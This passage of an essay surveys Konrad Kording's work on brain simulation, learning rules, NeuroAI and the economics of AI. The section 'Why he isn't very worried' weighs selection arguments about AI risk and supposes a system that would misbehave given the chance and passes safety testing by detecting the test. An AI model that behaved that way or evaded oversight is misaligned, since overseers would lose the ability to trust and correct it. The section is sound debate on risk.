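The dispute predates the panel. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate at Columbia University in which Sebastian Seung argued, against J. Anthony Movshon, that connectomes could reveal the brain's computations. Jain and Lichtman (2026) still call the connectome the "foundational blueprint of brain function". There is now some evidence on both sides.

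The best evidence against relying on wiring alone comes from the worm. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022, final version 2023), Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head while recording calcium signals from the others. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, and signals often flowed differently from what the anatomy predicts. This happens because worm neurons also communicate by releasing molecules outside their synapses. A table in *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) shows that the public data cover 188 neurons, of which the researchers stimulated 168. Excluding each neuron's effect on itself, they observed 23,264 of the 35,156 possible pairs, about two thirds. This map is only a start for Kording's purposes, because it gives average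 linear effects and he wants to know what happens when several inputs arrive together.

The best evidence for the value of wiring data comes from the fly. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen, Turaga and colleagues built a network with the measured connections of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They did not know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they set those values by training the network to detect motion. The model's neurons then responded much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues call this a workaround. It depends on knowing what the circuit is for, and if the assumed task changes, the values may need fitting again. The criticism is fair for most of the brain, where nobody can name the task so confidently, but Turaga's group did predict neural activity without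 measuring any ion channels.

A 2025 theoretical study by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar explains how both sides can be partly right. They gave two artificial networks the same connections but different neuron properties, and trained one to reproduce the other's output. The wiring often did not determine the activity inside the network, but recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to make the two networks agree.

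Newer models differ in how much they add to the wiring. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) joins the worm's connectome to models of its neural activity and its body to trace the pathways behind particular behaviors. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) simulate about 67,000 neurons of the mouse's visual cortex. They combine the connectome with measurements of synapses, cell types and activity, and training takes about ten hours on one graphics processor. At the other extreme, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behavior from an untrained simulation of the fly's nervous system. The simulation's inputs include the wiring and a prediction of which transmitter each neuron releases. This result is the most favorable to Turaga's bet, although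 a model can produce plausible behavior and still be wrong about what happens when someone silences a neuron.

### The compiler

The worm program could not reach large brains by stimulation alone, because nobody can stimulate everything in them. Haspel and colleagues already hoped that once they knew how each worm neuron affects the others, they could learn to predict those effects from wiring and molecules, then apply the same translation to larger brains. On the 2023 panel, Dong Song of the University of Southern California similarly proposed collecting the shapes and electrical recordings of many neurons and using machine learning to find a "translator" between the two. Kording answered that the data needed would depend on how complicated the translation is.

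By 2025 the translation had become his main proposal. In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Boyden and Körding (2025) compare neuroscience with electronics. Engineers can design a microchip because they know how its parts behave. Neuroscientists mostly guess at a mechanism and test the guess, and with so many possibilities, almost all guesses are wrong. Boyden and Körding want to stimulate and record a worm's neurons and then map the same worm's wiring and molecules, because existing data of these kinds come from different worms.

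The 2026 paper calls the translation a compiler, after the software that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. Building one would take four steps:

1. Stimulate synapses and pieces of neurons in living tissue, and measure how they respond, with and without drugs that alter them.
2. Preserve the same tissue and image its wiring and molecules. Expansion microscopy makes this practical by swelling the tissue until a light microscope can resolve fine detail.
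3. Train a model to predict the measured responses from the images.
4. Apply the model to tissue that has only been imaged, and run a simulation with the predicted values.

The compiler would give a range for each value, since similar-looking synapses can behave differently. It would also spare researchers from testing every combination of a neuron's 10,000 inputs, the problem that confined Kording to the worm. Kording and colleagues estimate that researchers would instead need to calibrate it on hundreds of classes of synapse and cell, each under several conditions. After that, the work would be mostly imaging, which is getting cheaper fast. By their rough figures, a dollar bought about 100 times as much expansion imaging in 2024 as in 2015, while the amount of data from electrical recordings doubles only about every seven years.

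No one has built such a compiler, and as of March 2026 the paired data to train it did not exist. The paper proposes the retina as a first test, because its input is light, its output is spikes and its cell types are well known. The authors write that if the method fails even there, the program fails. Another test, in the worm, would show whether adding molecules improves on the known connectome. They want the whole field to agree on the tests in advance. They distinguish their plan from the Blue Brain Project, an earlier attempt to simulate brain tissue in detail, because theirs puts shared measurements before models.

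A compiler would itself learn from correlations, which may no longer hold when a drug changes one of the molecules. So it matters that the paper requires compilers to predict the effects of drugs and other perturbations absent from their training.

The paper's appendix lists many other ways the approach could fail. Preserved tissue may not show the brain's momentary chemical state. Counting receptors may not reveal how well they work, and a compiler trained on one species may not transfer to another. According to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, Kording also told Juan Benet that synapses may be too complicated, that the number of molecules that matter is unknown, and that the work could become infeasible if it requires nanometer precision.

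The question he and Turaga left open in 2023 is still unanswered. Artificial networks tolerate small errors in their weights, but Kording and colleagues say it is unknown whether brains do. They recommend using large-scale measurements, such as average activity, to correct a model after it is compiled. This recommendation is a move toward Turaga's position. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result suggests that such corrections could help a lot.

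### Would a working simulation explain anything?

Haspel and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's line about not understanding what he could not create and note that some neuroscientists define understanding as the ability to build a simulation. But they call prediction only a first step. They hope that experiments on the simulation will lead to an explanation in terms such as memory, attention and decision-making.

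Kording's study of the 6502 chip gives reason to doubt that this will follow easily, since his field's standard methods failed to explain the chip even with a working simulation of it. Researchers with a perfect simulated worm would be in the same position. They could repeat any experiment more easily than with a living worm, but they would still need to know what to look for, so that part of Ryan's objection still holds.

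With Benet, Kording apparently separated "human science", which seeks principles that people can grasp, from "machine science", which can be useful without them. A simulation would be machine science. Boyden and Körding suggest screening drugs on a simulated worm, and the compiler paper gives the example of epilepsy, where a model of a patient's brain might forecast how surgery or stimulation would affect the spread of seizures. For these uses, the model only has to predict the effects of interventions correctly.

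The ethical questions become harder as simulations become more faithful. Kording and colleagues ask whether a simulated cat, if people ascribe feelings to it, would deserve the same protection as a real one, and who would own the contents of a brain. They give no answers and call for deeper analysis as working simulations come closer. The Benet summary lists moral objections among the risks that could halt the research. Compilers have an ethical advantage, because studying the anatomy of human brains raises far fewer objections than stimulating living ones.

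## 2021 to 2026: how brains and AI differ, and how dangerous AI is

Even a perfect simulation of an adult worm or mouse would not explain how its neurons came to do what they do. For that, Kording turns to deep learning. In SuperDataScience's *SDS 469* (2021), he told the host, Jon Krohn, that a deep learning system has lots of parameters, works out for each one whether a bigger or a smaller value would be better, and then changes them all at once. This "arguably is just what we mean with learning", he said. The Rhys Show's *Neuroscientist Konrad Kording reveals shocking truth about machine learning and the brain* (2023) covered a view of the brain based on deep learning. It also covered how Kording had arrived at gradient descent, the technical name for this way of adjusting weights. He has since given a talk called *Does the Brain Do Gradient Descent?*

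Blake Richards gives a reason to take the idea seriously in CBMM's *A Conversation with Prof. Blake Richards*. He says an animal has learned only if it has got better at something, and "otherwise you're just changing". So something must steer the changes in a brain toward improvement, though it could be quite crude. An animal that tried random changes and kept the helpful ones would also improve, but very slowly if it had billions of synapses.

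### What a synapse would need to know

The difficulty is credit assignment, which Kording had explained with his misplaced foot in salsa dancing. Backpropagation solves it for artificial networks, and a chain of two connections is enough to show why a brain can't simply do the same. An input x reaches a neuron through a synapse of strength w₁ and gives the neuron an activity of h. The neuron then drives the output y through a second synapse, of strength w₂:

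h = w₁x

y = w₂h

If the output should have been t, and the error is L = ½(y − t)², backpropagation gives this slope for the first synapse:

∂L/∂w₁ = (y − t) × w₂ × x

The first synapse has access to x and h, but not to the output error or to w₂, which belongs to a synapse on another cell. Suppose x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and t = 2. If w₂ is 2, the output is 1, which is too low, and w₁ should increase. If w₂ is −2, the output is −1, which is also too low, but now w₁ should decrease. The input and the neuron's activity are the same in both cases. A dopamine signal that the result was bad wouldn't help either, because the result is bad both times. In a real network, the synapse would need the strengths of all the connections between it and the output.

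Xaq Pitkow, in a Brain Inspired transcript from The Transmitter (2025), said that the brain's wiring makes its learning largely local, a constraint AI systems don't share. A brain could get around this if the neuron received the missing quantity as a separate signal, δ = (y − t) × w₂. The synapse would then need only to multiply δ by its input. The Benet interview covered one such scheme, in which each neuron has a "trainer" neuron that sends it an error signal, according to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, which does not separate Kording's words from Benet's. The scheme takes many more cells, and in the example above the trainer's connections would have to match w₂ at least in sign.

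Early in his career, Kording had worked on a version in which a single neuron would carry both h and δ. The show notes of another Brain Inspired episode link to his 2001 paper with Peter König on the idea, *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning with Two Sites of Synaptic Integration*. Many neurons in the cortex collect inputs in two places, near the cell body and on a long branch called the apical dendrite. Inputs near the cell body could set the neuron's activity (h), while those on the apical dendrite could set how its synapses change (δ). His later proposal about neurons near their spiking threshold doesn't need δ, because each neuron estimates its own effect on reward.

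Evidence that brains do any of this is lacking. According to the summary, nobody has clearly observed the paired neurons, and recordings during tasks show neurons responding without a visible second circuit for errors. Researchers can record most of a worm's neurons at once but not most of a large brain's. Even if researchers found a backward signal, it would be hard to interpret, because brain areas signal in both directions all the time, including during decisions, while an artificial network normally sends signals backward only to learn. By Kording's standard for causal claims, a convincing experiment would alter the suspected error signal and check that the synapses then change as predicted.

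### The embodied Turing test

*Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) presents credit assignment as something engineers could learn from brains. Kording wrote this white paper with 26 others, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Brains learn even though they are full of recurrence, meaning loops that feed a network's activity back into it. Large language models make little use of recurrence, partly because, according to the paper, engineers have no efficient way to assign credit in networks with loops.

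Zador and colleagues think the brain's solution might also save energy. Training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a human brain, which uses about 20 watts, for roughly 5,700 years. The comparison isn't quite fair, because millions of people can use a model after one training run, and a newborn's brain already has the results of a very long evolution.

Their main proposal is the embodied Turing test. In Alan Turing's original 1950 test, a machine passes if a human judge can't tell its conversation from a person's. In the new test, an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behavior can't be told apart from that of the living species. For example, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with simple animals such as worms and work up to primates.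 In 2022, Zador and colleagues wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

They chose animals because they thought most of the work of building general AI lay in perception and movement, which evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. Abstract thought is recent by comparison, so they expected the remaining step to human-level intelligence to be much smaller. AI has since advanced in the opposite order. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that the AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Noah Smith wrote on his blog Noahpinion that not many people had expected AI to "come for the mathematicians before it came for the truck drivers". The embodied test may still be a good measure of what AI lacks, but AI evidently did not need an animal's skills to do advanced mathematics.

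The white paper's other premise, that neuroscience drives progress in AI, is also in dispute. Good historical examples support it: findings about the cat's visual system inspired the convolutional networks used in image recognition, and research on animal learning inspired reinforcement learning. Zador and colleagues concede that the findings engineers use are often decades old. But according to Murray's *The promise of NeuroAI*, engineers usually solve a hard problem first, and neuroscientists then use the solution to form theories about the brain. Kording's own use of backpropagation fits this description fairly well. By October 2026, David Sussillo, another of the 27 authors, was describing in *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) how the two fields had diverged and where they might still meet.

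Behavioral tests also reveal little about mechanism, as Kording showed with a small network that behaved like a Bayesian. In *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test* (Middlebrooks, 2025), Nayebi says he wants machines to match animals' neural representations too. He points out that two brains of the same species differ even in the same area and with the same stimulus. So nobody should expect a perfect match from a machine.

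### How human and artificial intelligence differ

Today's models easily handle several of the tasks that Kording described to Krohn in 2021 as difficult for AI. He said that people can easily imagine a monkey jumping onto his shoulder during the call, but that it was remarkably hard for algorithms to add an object to a scene or explain what happens when someone drops a phone. When asked for a story about unicorns, GPT-3 had given them two horns each, and he concluded that "there's no real understanding".

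Kording offered Krohn two stories about the future. In one, researchers keep improving deep learning until it reasons as well as people do, and half of the world's intelligent beings are robots. In the other, which he credited to his friend Ben Recht, people rediscover regression every 30 years or so, get very excited, and then find out what it can't do. In the 1960s they found that a unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't compute XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Kording said he didn't know where between the two stories the field stood. In mathematics, at least, the first story now looks much closer to the truth.

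He also predicted that deep learning would need to work together with something like symbols, as the Go program AlphaGo did when it combined a network's judgment of a position with an explicit search through possible moves. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives this some support, because it is written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. But many people who made this prediction meant that symbols would have to be built into the network, and here they were needed only in the proof and the checker.

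Reliability was another difference. In 2021 Kording joked about putting stickers that read "empty trash bag" on expensive parked cars and watching self-driving cars crash into them, since image recognition often relied on the words on a label. He said the right sticker could also make a network mistake a banana for a toaster, while a person would just see a banana with a weird sticker. He thought nobody could guarantee that a network would never encounter such a trick. In 2022 Zador and colleagues similarly complained that a program could outplay people at a video game and then fail badly when a few pixels changed.

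According to the show notes of the Juan Benet Podcast, Kording's later view is that AI and humans are intelligent "along different dimensions". If so, it makes little sense to ask how close AI is to human intelligence, because AI can be far ahead on one dimension and behind on another. Video Highlight's summary, which again does not separate the speakers, lists several of these dimensions: people learn from fewer examples than AI, they remember their earlier thoughts and can reason about which ones worked, and they can simulate familiar situations in their heads, such as a conversation in a coffee shop.

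Whether people learn from less data than AI depends on what one counts as data. Kording told Krohn that GPT-3 had been trained on nearly all the text on the internet, while a person can reason from a very small dataset. Yet according to the summary, a language model's training data is minuscule next to a lifetime of human experience. Both can be true, since a child hears far fewer words than a model is trained on but takes in an enormous amount through the eyes and hands. Also according to the summary, training a model recreates evolution from scratch, whereas a child inherits its results. A fair comparison would have to include that inheritance, but nobody knows how to count it in examples.

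In 2021, Kording began his argument about understanding causes with curiosity. Most things you could do in a room, such as pushing on a random spot on the wall, change nothing, but the light switch does something. A system with a single task needs only the right move for that task. An animal doesn't know what it will have to do tomorrow, so it benefits from finding out now what the switch does. He thought animals come equipped with this curiosity and that it was hard to give machines the same desire. He connected it with continual learning, the ability to keep learning new tasks. A network trained only on pictures of summer would do badly in winter, while people have little trouble with the change.

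Training on more data solves the winter problem, but it doesn't produce a system that keeps learning throughout its life. The summary still describes machine learning as working mostly with correlations. That is a fair description of learning to predict text, but it fits less well when an AI agent changes a line of code, runs the program and sees what happens, because that is an intervention in Kording's sense. Text also contains many reports of other people's experiments. Researchers can test how much of this amounts to a general grasp of causes, and the answer will probably differ between code and physical settings such as a kitchen.

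### Why he isn't very worried

According to its show notes, the Benet interview explains why Kording "isn't very worried about AI replacing us". About twelve minutes of it deal with evolution, intelligence and AI risk. Video Highlight's summary of that part contains an argument that fits the description, though Benet may have supplied some of the steps:

1. AI systems multiply because developers copy and modify them and customers pay for them.
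2. Developers and customers choose systems that solve their problems.
3. A system that breaks out of its role does not solve their problems, so they don't copy it.
4. Over time, therefore, systems that stay in their roles will crowd out those that don't, and the more money is at stake, the stronger this pressure becomes.

Dan Hendrycks drew the opposite conclusion from evolution, arguing that competition would favor selfish AIs. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that developing AI is like domesticating animals, because people choose with foresight which systems to keep and can select for obedience, as dog breeders did. In a post also titled *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry explains that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is and that they had been trying to persuade each other for years. Their reassurance depends on people staying in charge of the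 copying, because ordinary natural selection would take over if AIs began to reproduce without supervision. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes this process in pests and bacteria, where those best at evading our efforts to destroy them go on to reproduce. Humans have eradicated one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort.

The third step is the weak one even while people do the copying, because they can select only on behavior they observe. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate systems would misbehave if they had a good opportunity, and that testing exposes 9 of them. Only 1 of the remaining 91 is then dangerous. But if that one passed because it detected the test, repeating the same test won't remove it, and its copies will pass too. Selection also needs many rounds and corrects mistakes only after they happen, which is fine for a chatbot that annoys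 customers but no help if the first serious breakout does irreversible damage.

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people now use contraception. The Benet summary includes the worry that since humans have "broken out of evolution's sandbox", AI might do something similar. Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known version of this argument uses ice cream, which people crave though it does little for their fitness. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope replies that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution could not have selected against the craving, whereas developers can penalize an AI for bad behavior when they see it. Evolution also worked indirectly, through genes, while developers train the whole system. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* instead judges the outcome by how many copies of their genes humans have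 made, which makes our species a great success.

Pope's reply is the better of the two, since a large population today doesn't show that people still want what evolution selected for. But like the other reply, it relies on developers seeing the behavior. A much more capable AI will have options that no earlier system had, and developers won't have seen what it does with them, just as evolution couldn't select for how people respond to ice cream before ice cream existed.

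Present AI systems may be too limited to break out in a serious way, so good behavior from them would not show that selection works. If they are that limited, their record gives no reason to expect more capable systems to behave as well.

The argument from selection also leaves out people who want harmful things. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligent AI would give to whoever uses it, whether or not it escapes control. A buyer who wants help with a weapon will select for a system that provides it.

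### The economics of intelligence

Kording has a second, well-documented reason to doubt that AI will replace people. In his post *Intelligence saturation*, he describes how he and Marinescu kept hearing opposite forecasts at work. Computer scientists told him that the price of using language models was halving about every six months, which comes to a thousandfold drop in five years. Economists told her that growth had been steady for 200 years despite many supposedly revolutionary technologies. The two spent about a year working out why the forecasts differed. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) argue that both sides overlook that AI grows at the speed of computing, while physical capital and labor do not.

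Economic models usually divide the economy into labor and capital. Kording and Marinescu's model divides each of these again, into intelligence tasks and physical tasks, as Penn Engineering's *How might AI shape the future of work* explains. Kording gave Penn Today the example of restacking books on a table. A more intelligent person might do it faster, but moving the books by hand still takes a minimum amount of time. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Kording and Marinescu use the example of an infinitely smart baseball batter, who would still miss some balls because they were out of reach or too fast.

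Kording and Marinescu express this with a standard formula, the constant elasticity of substitution function. In a simple version with equal weights, I is the amount of intelligence work, P is the amount of physical work, and output is

Y = (½I^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually report it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). With ρ = −1, σ is 0.5, and the two kinds of work need each other. If physical work stays fixed at 1, the formula becomes

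Y = 2I / (1 + I)

One unit of intelligence gives an output of 1. Nine units give 1.8, and no amount of intelligence will bring output to 2. But the ceiling exists only when σ is below 1, as the same calculation shows for other values:

| Intelligence (physical work fixed at 1) | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |

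Much of the disagreement between economists and computer scientists stems from different assumptions about σ and how fast P can grow. Kording told Penn Engineering that the model gives the two groups "a shared language to make their disagreements explicit". In the paper's baseline simulation, wages rise at first and then fall as automation proceeds. A ceiling on total output doesn't protect any particular job, since a person whose work is entirely intellectual can lose it to a cheaper machine even while the economy hardly grows.

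But intelligence can increase physical work as well. If AI designs better robots and factories and P doubles to 2, the ceiling doubles to 4. If P keeps pace with I, there is no ceiling, and nine units of each give an output of 9. How likely this is depends on what holds robots back. If it's mainly hardware, P will grow slowly for a long time, because someone has to mine the materials and build the machines. If it's mainly software, better AI could put a lot of existing machinery to work quickly. Smith's truck drivers are an example of the software case. Trucks have been able to carry freight for a century, but they needed human drivers because no machine could drive well enough.
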